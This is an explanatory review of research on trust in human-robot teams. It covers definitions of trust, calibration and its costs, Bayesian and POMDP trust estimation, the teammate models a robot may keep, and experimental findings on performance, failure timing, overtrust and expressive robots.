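# Trust in human-robot teams: what a robot must know about its human teammates

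## What does it mean to trust a robot teammate?

In a human-robot team, people and robots divide up a job and depend on each other to finish it. Research on trust in such teams concerns how the human members repeatedly decide whether to leave the robot to act, monitor it, or step in. This research draws on psychology for its account of trust, and on robotics and decision theory for methods by which a robot can estimate a person's trust and act on the estimate.

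*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm and a person clearing a table that holds three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The arm reaches for one object at a time, and the person can let it continue or pick the object up first. People tended to let the arm take the bottles, but inexperienced participants stopped it when it moved toward the wine glass because they were afraid the glass would fall and break. The arm could in fact handle every object on the table.

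### An attitude or a willingness

*Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette, 2020) found little agreement on what trust is, but many studies of robots borrow a definition from older work on autopilots and industrial controllers. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and failure could harm them. By this definition, people don't need to trust a robot arm if it cannot fail, or if its failure would do little or no harm, as when it handles a sealed plastic bottle.

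The main rival definition comes from workplace research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. At the table, the attitude is how well the person thinks the arm will do, and the willingness is whether they are prepared to let it have the glass. *Trust Us*, a conference paper that compares the two definitions, treats the willingness as the result of weighing the attitude against perceived risk. Lee and See prefer to define trust as the attitude because intentions and behaviour also depend on workload, self-confidence and other factors. That seems the better choice for robotics too, since a robot that treats willingness as trust may mistake a busy person for a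 trusting one.

Mayer and colleagues also name ability, benevolence and integrity as the qualities that make one person seem trustworthy to another. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a gifted analyst may be bad with customers. Benevolence is wanting to do the other person good for reasons beyond profit, as a mentor might. Integrity is holding to principles the other person finds acceptable. A lack of any of these can undermine trust, and predictability does not make up for it. For example, staff can predict how a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news will react, so they keep bad news to themselves.

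Lee and See adapt this scheme to machines by sorting the information a person might go on:

- **Performance** is what the machine does and has done. For the arm, that means its record with glasses. It corresponds to ability.
- **Process** is how the machine works and whether its methods suit the situation: whether the camera can make out clear glass, say, or the gripper can sense how hard it is squeezing. It corresponds to integrity.
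- **Purpose** is why the designers built the machine, and whether people are using it for that. An arm for moving cardboard boxes deserves less trust with stemware, however good its record with boxes. It corresponds to benevolence.

Purpose corresponds only loosely to benevolence. Mayer and colleagues limit their definition to trustees whom people see as acting with a will of their own, and Lee and See point out that automation has no intentions except those its designers built into it. Chen and colleagues set the problem aside by assuming that people do not expect the robot arm to deceive them, so trust depends mainly on how able the arm seems. That assumption is reasonable for clearing a table but less safe in general, because people readily attribute motives to machines.

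Trust that rests on only one kind of information tends to be fragile. Someone who knows only that a robot arm has succeeded twenty times has no other reason to trust it when it drops the next glass. Trust in automation can also develop in a different order from trust between people, which often begins with performance and ends in something like faith. In one experiment that Lee and See review, operators read a description of the automation's purpose and started out with faith in it; predictability mattered only later.

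### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude toward the robot. It differs from trustworthiness, which is how much the robot deserves trust in a given task, and from reliance, which is the behaviour of leaving the robot to act, following its advice, or not checking it. Any of the three can change without the others changing.

A robot's trustworthiness, a person's trust in it, and their reliance on it can each change while the other two stay the same. If the rubber on a kitchen robot's gripper wears smooth overnight, the arm becomes less trustworthy, but people who haven't seen it drop anything will trust it and leave it alone as before. If the rubber is fine but a colleague mentions that the same model broke a decanter in another kitchen, trust falls although the arm hasn't changed, and a person with both hands in the sink will still leave it to work. If someone who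 has been stepping in at every glass walks off to answer the phone, they rely on the arm more, though neither the arm nor their opinion of it has changed.

Ososky, Schuster and colleagues (2013) give another example in *Building Appropriate Trust in Human-Robot Teams*. A soldier may always send the robot to deal with a bomb, however confident they are of disarming it themselves, because the task is dangerous. Lee and See mention the reverse case, in which operators trust an automatic system and intend to use it but don't have time to switch it on.

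### Calibration, and what each error costs

Trust is calibrated when it matches the robot's trustworthiness in the task at hand. For simplicity, we can treat a person's trust as the success rate they expect. If a robot arm succeeds 70% of the time, someone who expects 95% overtrusts it and someone who expects 40% undertrusts it.

How much those errors matter depends on the stakes. The first three rows of the table below give the points that Chen and colleagues assigned to each outcome, and the last two are calculated from those points.

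| | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Arm fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Success rate at which leaving the arm alone breaks even | 0% | 67% | 75% |
| Average points per attempt for an arm that succeeds 70% of the time | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.6 |

A well-calibrated partner lets this arm, which succeeds 70% of the time, move the bottles and the can, but takes the glass. Someone who expects it to succeed 95% of the time lets it move the glass too, expecting to gain 2.4 points each time but losing 0.6 on average. Someone who expects 40% also takes the can, giving up 0.2 points on average. Undertrust loses so little here only because the arm is mediocre. With an arm that never drops anything, taking the glass would give up 3 points. Taking it from the 70% arm is sensible, so an intervention is not in itself a sign that trust has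 gone wrong.

Outside the laboratory, people have made both errors at much higher stakes. Lee and See describe pilots who trusted an autopilot and failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Researchers call this inappropriate reliance misuse. The opposite is disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and undermined the controllers' potential benefits.

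A person's trust can also match a robot's average reliability without matching its reliability at each task. Imagine an arm that succeeds with 95% of bottles and 45% of cans. A person who expects 70% for both is right on average about an even mix but wrong about every object, and loses 1.3 points on each can they let the arm take. Lee and See therefore add two requirements. Specificity means that trust follows the particular function and moment rather than the machine as a whole. Resolution means that a large difference in capability produces a similarly large difference in trust. However, Jonker and Tielman note that research on AI still has no single definition of "appropriate trust".

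### What makes it a team, and whether "teammate" is the right word

A person can trust or distrust a dishwasher in all these ways. Teamwork adds a shared goal, so a broken glass is a failure for both the person and the robot. It also adds a division of labour. Ososky and colleagues would give the robot the parts it does better or more safely and leave the rest to the person. The two also depend on each other. The arm's success depends on whether the person lets it finish, so the arm, unlike a dishwasher, can use an estimate of that person. In some teams the person supervises and can take control, and in others the two work more like peers.

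The robot also has a body. Rezaei Khavas and colleagues list mobility, embodiment and unfamiliarity to the public among the features that distinguish robots from other automation. A moving arm can break a glass or hit someone, and an undo command can't reverse the damage.

People disagree about whether any of this makes a machine a "teammate." In Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni calls the word "partner" a mistake because it makes AI sound human, and he would rather treat AI as a powerful tool. Margaryan (2025) argues similarly in *AI is not an agent*. *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a post on a forum for human-factors specialists, reports a more specific objection: machines have little self-awareness and lack robust mental models, the internal pictures of a task or a partner that people use to predict what will happen next. Search-and-rescue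 dogs, the usual counterexample, show that a partner need not think like a person. But handlers know from long experience what dogs can and cannot do, and few people have that experience with robots. Ososky and colleagues mention a soldier in Iraq who ran through machine-gun fire to "rescue" his robot.

Calling a machine a "teammate" has some effect on people, though not reliably the intended one. Alexandra Harris-Watson, a psychologist interviewed by Hoffa in *Teammate or tool?*, says research has not yet shown that calling AI a teammate is beneficial. In one experiment in *What's in a Name?* (2026), 505 students imagined an AI joining their team as either a "tool" or a "teammate". The "teammate" label led them to see the AI as having more of a mind, and students who saw it that way were more willing to work with it. Once the researchers accounted for this perception, the label itself made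 students less willing. *Working With AI* (2026), by Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues, found with 217 participants that assigning a label did not change how people saw the AI, although those who saw it as a teammate reported a more cohesive team. Both experiments used written scenarios about AI at work, so they are weak evidence about people working beside a moving robot arm.

RC Trust's *Tool or Team-Mate?* (2026) distinguishes between what a system does, what role it ought to have, and how people experience it. This distinction resolves much of the disagreement. Judged by what it does, the table-clearing arm is a teammate, because it does part of a shared job and its partner depends on it. This does not mean that anyone should hold the arm responsible for a broken glass, or that its partner feels any companionship.

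### How a robot can reason about trust it cannot see

Trust is a hidden state, which the robot cannot observe and must infer from evidence. The standard method, Bayesian updating, starts with a probability for each possibility and adjusts it according to how well that possibility predicts what happens. Suppose the robot initially considers high and low trust equally likely, and that 80% of people with high trust, but only 30% of people with low trust, leave it alone when it handles the wine glass. If its partner leaves it alone, the probability of high trust rises to 0.5 × 0.8 divided by (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3), or about 73%. If the partner steps in, it falls to about 22%. Bottles are much less informative. If 98% of high-trust people and 95% of low-trust people leave the robot alone with a bottle, seeing someone do so raises the estimate only from 50% to 51%. The updated probabilities are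 called the robot's "belief", a technical term that does not imply the robot has a mind.

To choose actions as well, the robot needs a model of how one step leads to the next, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). At the table, the state is the set of objects still there, and each robot action is reaching for one of them. The model gives the probability of each next state once the robot and the person have acted, and a reward for each outcome, such as the points above. A policy is a rule for picking an action in every state, and solving the MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward over time. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the next one. This is hard to satisfy with people, because whether someone grabs the glass may depend on everything they have watched the arm do so far. Chen and colleagues address this by using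 a single number, the person's trust, in place of the whole history.

The robot cannot observe a person's trust directly, so its planning problem becomes a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which part of the state is hidden and the robot acts on its belief about that part. In the model that Chen and colleagues built, the robot sees the objects but not the person's trust, which runs from 1 to 7, so its belief assigns a probability to each of the seven levels. It updates these probabilities using what the person does and how its own attempts turn out, because success tends to raise trust and failure to lower it. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) uses the same kind of model for a robot whose partner can take over when it runs into an incident. Because the policy depends on the belief, an action can be worth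 taking partly for what the person's response reveals, or for its effect on their trust later. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a single number doesn't capture what a person trusts the robot arm to do, so two people with the same score may trust it for quite different things.

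## What must a robot represent about its human teammates?

The robot needs more than a trust score to choose the right response when someone stops it. Suppose two people with the same score both stop the table-clearing arm as it reaches for a wine glass. One doubts that the arm's camera can detect clear glass, and the other hasn't finished their wine. A demonstration might reassure the first person, but the second wants the arm to leave the glass where it is.

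Research on human-robot teams suggests six things a robot may need to represent about a person: their idea of the right way to do the task, their beliefs about the robot, their trust in it, their goals, their abilities and willingness to help, and their attention and workload.

### What goes wrong without each one

Someone who always clears the breakables first may see a robot arm start with the bottles, conclude that it is malfunctioning, and take over, even though the order doesn't affect the result. The arm can't predict which of two equally good plans will look like a mistake unless it represents how the person expects the task to be done. It is harder to decide whether the arm should give up a more efficient plan to match what people expect.

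A robot needs to estimate what a person believes about its abilities, its goals and how it works. Without that estimate, it can detect that the person has stepped in but can't tell what would change their mind. If someone thinks the gripper squeezes too hard, the arm could pick up an egg to show otherwise, but this wouldn't reassure someone who thinks the camera can't see glass.

Estimating a person's trust helps a robot predict whether that person will let it act, monitor it or step in. Without this estimate, the robot may begin a long reach that a distrustful person will interrupt. Failing to recognize excessive trust is more dangerous. For example, an arm that drops one glass in four may rely on a person to catch its mistakes when that person trusts it completely and has stopped watching.

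Teammates can misunderstand each other's goals even when everyone wants the mission to succeed. In *Computational Mechanisms for Mental Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, Scheutz analyses an exercise in which a commander with a rough map directs a searcher by audio link through rooms that neither has visited. The commander tells the searcher to head for some steps and turn right before them. The searcher, who expected to climb the steps, asks whether to stay off them, and the commander confirms. The searcher catches the error by remembering what the commander had seemed to want and comparing it with the new instruction. A robot with no record of the commander's goal could not make that comparison and might climb the steps.

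A robot that asks for help also needs to know whether the person is able and willing to help. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a survey, describes a team's shared knowledge as divided into task models, which cover goals, required skills and workload, and role models, which cover what each member can do. A robot arm that doesn't estimate people's abilities may pass a heavy pan to someone with a bad wrist. If it doesn't estimate willingness, it may wait for someone who could help but has decided that the dishes are the robot's job.

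A teammate's attention and workload affect how the robot should interpret everything else about them. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) uses how much attention a person pays to the end of the robot's arm as one indicator of trust. But a cook may look away because they trust the arm or because the soup is boiling over, and looking away indicates trust only in the first case. Workload may also change how well the person performs. The computer model in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) assumes that stress builds up with workload and makes people perform worse. In the simulation, this affects collaboration and trust.

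### Keeping track of what a teammate has noticed

Attention also determines what a person knows about their surroundings. According to *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams* (2024), people in human teams who suspect that a teammate misunderstands the situation change their own plans or speak up. A robot can do the same only if it stores the teammate's beliefs about the situation separately from its own.

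In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) built a robot that keeps two maps of a house. One records where the robot has located objects, and the other records where a person probably thinks those objects are. Whenever the robot's camera detects the person, the software uses their hips and shoulders to estimate which way they are facing. It then fills in a likely path since the last sighting, works out which objects the person could have seen along the way, and updates those objects on the second map.

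In their simulated test, a person returns to a house where the children have thrown a party and moved most of the objects. The person takes a quick walk around and then wants to cook, clean or do something else. The robot looks for objects whose positions differ between the two maps, and a language model picks out the ones that matter for the chosen activity. If the person wants to cook, the robot would mention the missing pan but not the books. The researchers also ran the system on a real robot, but they measured its accuracy only in simulation, in scenes lasting about a minute.

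The method assumes that a person notices any object they face, although people can overlook things in plain sight. It also copies objects onto the person's map from the robot's own map, so it cannot represent that the person has seen something the robot missed.

Scheutz proposes a similar way to track beliefs in conversation. The robot separates facts, which it treats as true, from the beliefs it attributes to other people, which may be false. When a teammate says something, the robot drops any of its own beliefs that conflict with the message, adds what follows from it, and makes the same changes to its model of everyone else who heard. It should then speak up when it knows something a teammate wants to know, or when it can correct a teammate's false belief. These rules assume that teammates are sincere and that people believe what they hear. Scheutz had not yet tested the rules thoroughly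 with people new to the system, but reports that they worked in simple interactions with robots.

### Calculating trust from the person's beliefs

The six items overlap. For example, a robot might not need to store trust separately, because it can calculate trust from what the person believes about the robot and how they think the task should go. *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do this with three kinds of model. Each model describes a task's starting situation, available actions with their costs, and goal in a form that planning software can solve.

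- **The robot's own model** contains the actions the robot can take and the goals it pursues, according to its own software.
- **The person's models of the robot** form a set, because the person may be unsure what kind of robot they are dealing with. Each model in the set has a probability.
- **The person's task model** is their idea of the best way to do the job, whoever does it. It may come from their own experience, from watching experts or from an institution's rules, and it need not be the best way for this particular robot.

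The person forms a "contract" from the task model, a standard the robot's behaviour has to meet. "Put the purple block in the bowl" is one contract, and "put it there without moving anything else" is a stricter one. A robot may deserve trust under the first but not the second.

Trust then depends on how likely the person thinks it is that the robot will meet the contract:

P(contract met) = sum over all the person's models of [P(model) × P(contract met, given that model)]

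Zahedi and colleagues let trust be any quantity that rises with this probability, and the example below uses the probability itself.

Imagine a person who wants a robot to lift a heavy block. They know that the robot is one of two equally likely types, a strong one that always lifts the block and a weak one that never does. Their trust is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.5. To decide whether to rely on the robot, they compare two values:

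Value of relying = P × gain − (1 − P) × loss

Value of refusing = −(cost of refusing)

If a successful lift earns 10 points, a failed one loses 20 and refusing to rely on the robot loses 2, then relying on it has an expected value of 30P − 20, where P is the person's estimate of the robot's chance of success. That exceeds −2 only when P is above 0.6. A person who puts P at 0.5 would expect to lose 5 points by relying on the robot, so they refuse and lose 2. If refusing lost 8 points instead, perhaps because nobody else could move the block, the threshold would fall to 0.4 and the same person would rely on the robot with no change in trust.

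The person updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule while watching the robot. One successful lift rules out the weak type and raises trust to 1. If the strong type failed one lift in ten, a single failure would cut the probability that the robot is strong from 50% to 9%, and the person would expect the next lift to succeed only about 8% of the time. Explanations can also change the probabilities.

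In the framework, trust is appropriate when it is calibrated to the contract, meaning that the person's probability that the robot will meet the contract equals its actual chance of doing so. By this standard, our undecided person undertrusts the strong robot and overtrusts the weak one, although they have reasoned well from what they know. Only undertrusting the strong robot affects the outcome. The person loses 2 points by refusing when relying on it would have gained 10, so a strong robot has good reason to show what it can do. If the robot is weak, the person is right to refuse anyway.

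The weak point in this definition is that Zahedi and colleagues calculate the robot's actual chance of success from its own model of itself. If the gripper has worn smooth and the software doesn't detect the wear, the robot will lead people to trust it too much and treat that level of trust as appropriate.

### Testing the framework with videos

Zahedi and colleagues also use the models to represent the three kinds of information that Lee and See distinguish. Performance corresponds to the actions in the person's model of the robot, purpose to its goals, and process to how closely the robot's best plan matches the person's own.

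A common way to connect plans with probabilities is to assume that people expect low-effort plans but allow for some inefficiency, so a plan becomes exponentially less likely as the effort it takes rises. At one typical setting, a plan that takes two more units of effort than the direct one is about 14% as likely. Someone who sees a robot take a detour should therefore suspect that it plans badly or has a different goal.

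They tested these ideas online with 123 people, who played the part of buyers advising a chief executive on whether to purchase a robot. Participants read about a task, looked at a picture of the robot and filled in a 15-item trust questionnaire. They then watched a video of the robot at work and answered again. Each person saw one of six videos:

- **Performance:** the robot either lifted a heavy block onto another block or tried and failed.
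- **Process:** the robot had to put a purple block in a bowl, and participants knew that it should do so in the easiest way. It either took the purple block within reach or moved red blocks aside to get at another purple one underneath.
- **Purpose:** two people were competing to stack blocks, and participants wanted the robot to help their friend. It helped either the friend or the rival.

The table gives the change in overall trust as an effect size, which is the change in the average score divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

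| Scenario | After the favourable video | After the unfavourable video |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | +1.14 | −1.47 |
| Process | +0.97 | +0.65 |
| Purpose | +0.66 | −0.15 (not statistically significant) |

All three favourable videos raised trust, and the failed lift lowered it sharply. Trust rose even after the robot succeeded by the inefficient route. Participants' ratings of its performance rose a lot (1.21), while their ratings of its process hardly changed (0.10).

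Zahedi and colleagues conclude that an inefficient process matters less to people when the robot gets the job done. That is plausible, especially since participants had not seen the robot work before the video, so even a clumsy success was evidence that it could do the job. But this explanation makes the experiment a weaker test of the framework. The formula predicts that trust should rise if participants only wanted the block in the bowl, but probably fall if they also wanted it done the easy way. The researchers told participants about the easy way but did not measure which contract they had in mind, so the formula is consistent with either result.

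The purpose result has a simpler explanation. The five questions meant to measure purpose ask whether the participant has faith that the robot will complete its task, not whose side the robot is on. A robot that stacks the rival's blocks still shows that it can do the task. Only 18 people saw that video, so a modest fall in trust would also have been hard to detect.

### Capability and intention

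These participants rated robots but did not have to decide whether to leave one in charge during a task. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) studied both ratings and decisions in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*. They recruited 400 people online for a game with a simulated drone. Half believed that a robot chose where the drone went, and half that another player did, although software made the choices in both cases.

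In each round of the first task, the drone could search one of two locations that differed in weather and number of targets. Participants said where they would send it, and predicted where it would go and whether it would succeed. Then they either let it decide or gave up three points to choose the location themselves.

The drone's pilot was either capable or less capable, and either risk-seeking or cautious. A capable pilot succeeded every time in clear weather, 83% of the time in rain and 66% of the time in thunderstorms. A less capable pilot succeeded 66% of the time in clear weather and never in rain or thunderstorms. After five rounds, participants moved on to two new tasks without seeing any more outcomes. Mapping required the same skill at taking photographs, but the choice was now between accuracy and coverage. Fire-fighting involved the same choice about risk and required a new skill.

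People formed separate impressions of a robot's capability and its intention, meaning its appetite for risk. Among those who believed they had a robot partner, between 53% and 70% picked the right description of it from four options, depending on the robot's type. They also carried the two impressions over to new tasks separately. On a 100-point scale, capability ratings shifted by 14 points and risk-taking ratings by 22 when the task changed from searching to mapping. From searching to fire-fighting, the shifts were 17 and 16 points. The differences are small but in the directions the researchers predicted.

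Overall trust alone poorly predicted whether people left the drone in charge. Xie and colleagues predicted the decisions better by adding capability, intention and the participant's own preference. The effect of intention depended on whether it matched that preference. Their fitted coefficients imply that each extra 10 points of perceived risk-taking raised the odds of delegation by about 24% among people who preferred the riskier option and lowered them by about 16% among people who did not. A robot that tracked only trust would miss this difference and might try to win over a cautious partner by showing its willingness to take risks.

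The half who believed their partner was human reported trusting it more, but they did not delegate significantly more often. This is another reason not to use trust ratings to predict behaviour.

Nobody in either experiment stood next to a robot, which may have affected the results. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), people who worked with a physical robot kept its autonomy to a minimum and trusted it only conditionally, while people in the virtual version described it as supportive. The drone study is therefore better evidence of which beliefs people use than of how often they would leave a real machine alone.

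### Starting from how teammates depend on each other

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, begin with the job instead of the person's mind. They ask what each team member lacks that the job requires, such as skill, knowledge, battery charge or time, and who could supply it. These dependencies are hard if the job cannot go ahead without help, and soft if help is optional but makes the team faster or more reliable, as when someone mentions that it has started to rain.

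Designers using this method break a task into parts and rate how well each team member could do each part and how well the others could support them. They then work out what each member must be able to observe and predict about the others, and when members must be able to direct one another. They aim for just enough information, because too much can be as big a problem as too little.

Johnson and colleagues used the method in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, a US defence agency's competition in which each team remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose and attach it to a spigot.

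| Part of the task | Robot | Human operator | What the team built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping its balance | Must manage alone | Can hardly help, because signals arrive at least half a second late | A more reliable walking program |
| Recognising the hose | Cannot | Finds it easy | A virtual hose that the operator drags into position in the robot's 3D map |
| Positioning the hand | Not fully reliable | Not fully reliable | Controls for both, with a virtual arm that turns red when the real one can't reach |
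| Checking the grip | Cannot | Can, from the right angle | A 3D view that the operator can turn |

The team also tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful attempt and replaying it. This kept failing because the robot could not check its grip and the operator no longer had a chance to check it. The team fixed this by letting the operator preview each step and then change, repeat or skip it. In the five hose runs, the operator used 50 of these recorded sequences. Half ran without intervention, and eight failed, but the team recovered each time.

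The team came first of 26, with 52 points out of 60 to the runner-up's 39. This shows that the design method can work, but a competition can't separate the method's effect from the skill of the programmers and the operator.

The approach also suggests that much of the inventory need not be inside the robot. The designers worked out in advance what the operator could do and would need to see, and built the answers into the interface. None of the features in the table required the robot to estimate the operator's trust. This works when designers know the job and can assess the operator beforehand, but less well for a household robot, which may have to hand a pan to an unfamiliar guest.

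### How much of this does a simple task need?

Representing everything takes a lot of computation. If each of the six items could take just three values, there would be 729 combinations, and a robot that treated the items as related might have to track a probability for each combination. Representing beliefs about beliefs takes even more. In Scheutz's example, a bystander hears the exchange about the steps. The bystander could keep track of what the searcher and the commander each wanted throughout, but this might not change anything the bystander does.

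A reasonable test for including an item of information about a teammate is whether a different value would change how the robot acts. If it wouldn't, the robot can leave the item out.

| Item | The robot can usually do without it when |
|---|---|
| Idea of the right way to do the task | There is only one sensible way, or nobody is watching |
| Beliefs about the robot | The task stays the same, so a trust score predicts behaviour well enough |
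| Trust | The person cannot step in, and the robot does not need them to monitor it |
| Goals | The instructions settle what the person wants |
| Abilities and willingness | The robot never needs help |
| Attention and workload | The robot never needs a quick intervention, and nothing important changes out of the person's sight |

An arm that clears only plastic bottles passes nearly all of these tests. It must track the person's hands to avoid hitting them, but it has little need to represent what the person thinks of it. When the arm handles a wine glass, a trust score helps it predict whether the person will step in. If the arm then starts loading a dishwasher, the score becomes less useful, because the person may trust its grip but not its ability to stack plates. If the arm is only unsure whether someone has finished their wine, it can ask that person.

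## What makes people trust a robot more or less?

To update its estimate of someone's trust, a robot needs to know which events raise or lower trust, and roughly by how much. Researchers have tested many possible influences, from how often a robot fails to whether it nods while listening. Their most consistent finding is that people trust robots that do the job well, although people sometimes watch a robot fail and then follow it anyway.

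### Performance comes first, on thin evidence

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) pooled the results of studies published between 1996 and 2010 and sorted the possible influences on trust into three groups. Robot factors include performance, such as reliability and false alarms, and attributes, such as the robot's personality, its closeness to the person and how humanlike it is. Human factors include expertise, workload, personality and attitudes toward robots. Environmental factors cover the task and the team, such as task complexity and the team members' culture.

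Ten papers reported correlations and 11 reported experiments. A correlation of 0.1 is small and 0.4 is large. The experimental column uses the same measure of effect size that the previous section used for the robot videos, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Factor | Correlation with trust (studies) | Effect on trust in experiments (studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, overall | 0.24 (8) | 0.67 (8) |
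| Robot performance | 0.34 (5) | 0.71 (2) |
| Robot attributes | 0.03 (5) | 0.47 (8) |
| Environment | 0.11 (4) | 0.47 (5) |
| Human | 0.09 (7) | −0.02 (2) |

A correlation of 0.34 means robot performance accounts for about 12% of the variation in trust. An effect of 0.71 means a typical person in the more favourable condition reports more trust than about 76% of people in the other condition. So performance matters a good deal but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

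The rest of the ranking is less certain. Attributes barely matter in the first column and matter moderately in the second. The experimental figure for performance comes from only two studies, though their results are close (0.71 and 0.74). Of the two experiments on human factors, one found almost no effect and the other a large negative one, so their average is not very informative. Averaging can also hide real effects. If confidence in one's own skill lowers trust in a robot and a trusting disposition raises it, a category that contains both may average out near zero. Hancock and colleagues warn that the result for human factors may be weak only because few people had studied them.

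Nearly all these studies measured trust once, with a questionnaire after the interaction. The table therefore shows what people report, which doesn't always match how they act. Soldiers' behaviour suggests that performance matters in the field too. One bomb disposal unit named its robot Sgt. Talon and awarded it promotions and Purple Hearts for its work. Another robot, SWORD, went to Iraq in 2007 to support combat operations, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly.

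Hancock led an update ten years later, *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021), which kept the three groups and found significant influences in each, including the human group. *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation* summarises the update and reports that robot factors still outweighed human ones. It gives satisfaction with the interaction as an example of a human factor that was now significant. Satisfaction is an odd cause to list, since people may be satisfied with a robot because they could trust it.

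A more recent synthesis also favours performance, with a catch. McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, covered studies from 2011 to mid-2020 and grouped them by what the person risked:

- relying on a robot that might not be competent
- giving a robot personal information
- losing money in an economic game
- standing near a large, heavy robot.

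Trust was most likely to rise in the group of experiments that varied the robot's performance. But this result came from a model that assessed each group separately, and the groups did not differ significantly in the model that compared them. McKenna and colleagues therefore have evidence that better performance raises trust, but not that it does so more than the other influences.

### When the failure happens

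A success rate leaves out the order of events. Two people might each watch the table-clearing arm move ten glasses and drop one of them. The first person sees the drop at the start, before the arm has shown it can do anything, while the second sees it after nine successes. Both have seen a 90% success rate, but their trust in the arm may differ during the task.

*Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) measured how trust changes when a robot fails during a task. Participants took a robot around an obstacle course and could choose how much of the driving to leave to it. The researchers made the robot unreliable at different points in the run and regularly asked participants whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same. Early failures lowered trust during the run more than late ones did. A questionnaire at the end did not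 detect this loss, which is a serious problem for a field that relies on such questionnaires. Trust also lagged behind changes in the robot's reliability.

A person's most recent memory of a robot can also affect trust. *Modeling and Evaluating Trust Dynamics in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2024) cites a study in which people whose latest memory of a robot was a failure distrusted its competence more. This is compatible with Desai and colleagues' findings, because early failures can slow the growth of trust during the work, and a recent failure can dominate when someone looks back and gives a single rating. The answer therefore depends on when the researcher asks. People who build mathematical models of trust have to choose how much weight to give each event.

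A robot can also gain trust because of what another robot does. In *Investigating Cross-Agent Trust Transfer* (2026), by Hei, Gioumatzidou and colleagues, people worked on drawings with a small humanoid robot that gave advice and a robot arm that drew. Accurate advice from the humanoid also raised trust in the arm, while inaccurate advice did not change it. If this asymmetry holds up, an unreliable arm could gain unearned trust by working next to a good adviser.

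### Following a robot that has already failed

The two best-known demonstrations of overtrust are about a decade old. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide each participant to a meeting room. For half of them, it first went into the wrong room and circled there. Later a fire alarm sounded and artificial smoke filled the corridor. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which pointed participants toward an exit they had not used before, although they could have left the way they came in.

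All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had just watched it get lost. In a follow-up, the robot directed six other people toward a dark room with furniture blocking the doorway. Two squeezed past the furniture, two stayed beside the robot until the experimenters fetched them, and two left the way they had come.

The follow-up is better evidence of overtrust than the main experiment. Going to an unfamiliar exit that an emergency robot points out is defensible in a smoky corridor, even if the robot guided people poorly ten minutes earlier. Squeezing past furniture into a dark room is much harder to defend, but only two people did that.

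Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) studied a calmer setting in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* Forty people visited a house where a robot either worked properly or showed faults in its navigation and memory. The robot then asked them to throw away someone else's unopened letters, pour orange juice on a plant and use the owner's laptop with a password it gave them. Nearly everyone followed the requests about the letters and the laptop, and about two-thirds poured the juice.

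The faults lowered visitors' ratings of the robot's reliability and trustworthiness but made no substantial difference to whether they complied. Compliance depended more on the request, particularly on whether its effects could be undone. This is the clearest case so far of trust falling while reliance does not. Visitors may have complied out of politeness, or because they assumed that a university experiment wouldn't let them do real harm. Either explanation would also apply to some of the people in the smoke.

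Later studies have mostly varied these set-ups rather than repeated them, and their results are mixed. In a virtual maze study by Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), poor guidance roughly halved people's reported trust, and people who reported less trust tended to reject the robot's help in the next round. Real smoke, a physical robot and the time people had to think may each help explain why the evacuation study's results were different. The behavior of its 26 evacuees doesn't show that people generally ignore robot failures.

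### Does an expressive robot earn more trust?

Designers often give robots faces, gestures and friendly voices in the hope that people will trust them more. Xu, Chen and You (2023), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot*, combined 44 effect sizes from studies with 4,147 people and found that social cues had a small positive effect on trust on average. Facial expressions and movement had medium to large effects. In children, however, Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2021), in *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots*, found tentative evidence that humanlike features lower trust in a robot's competence.

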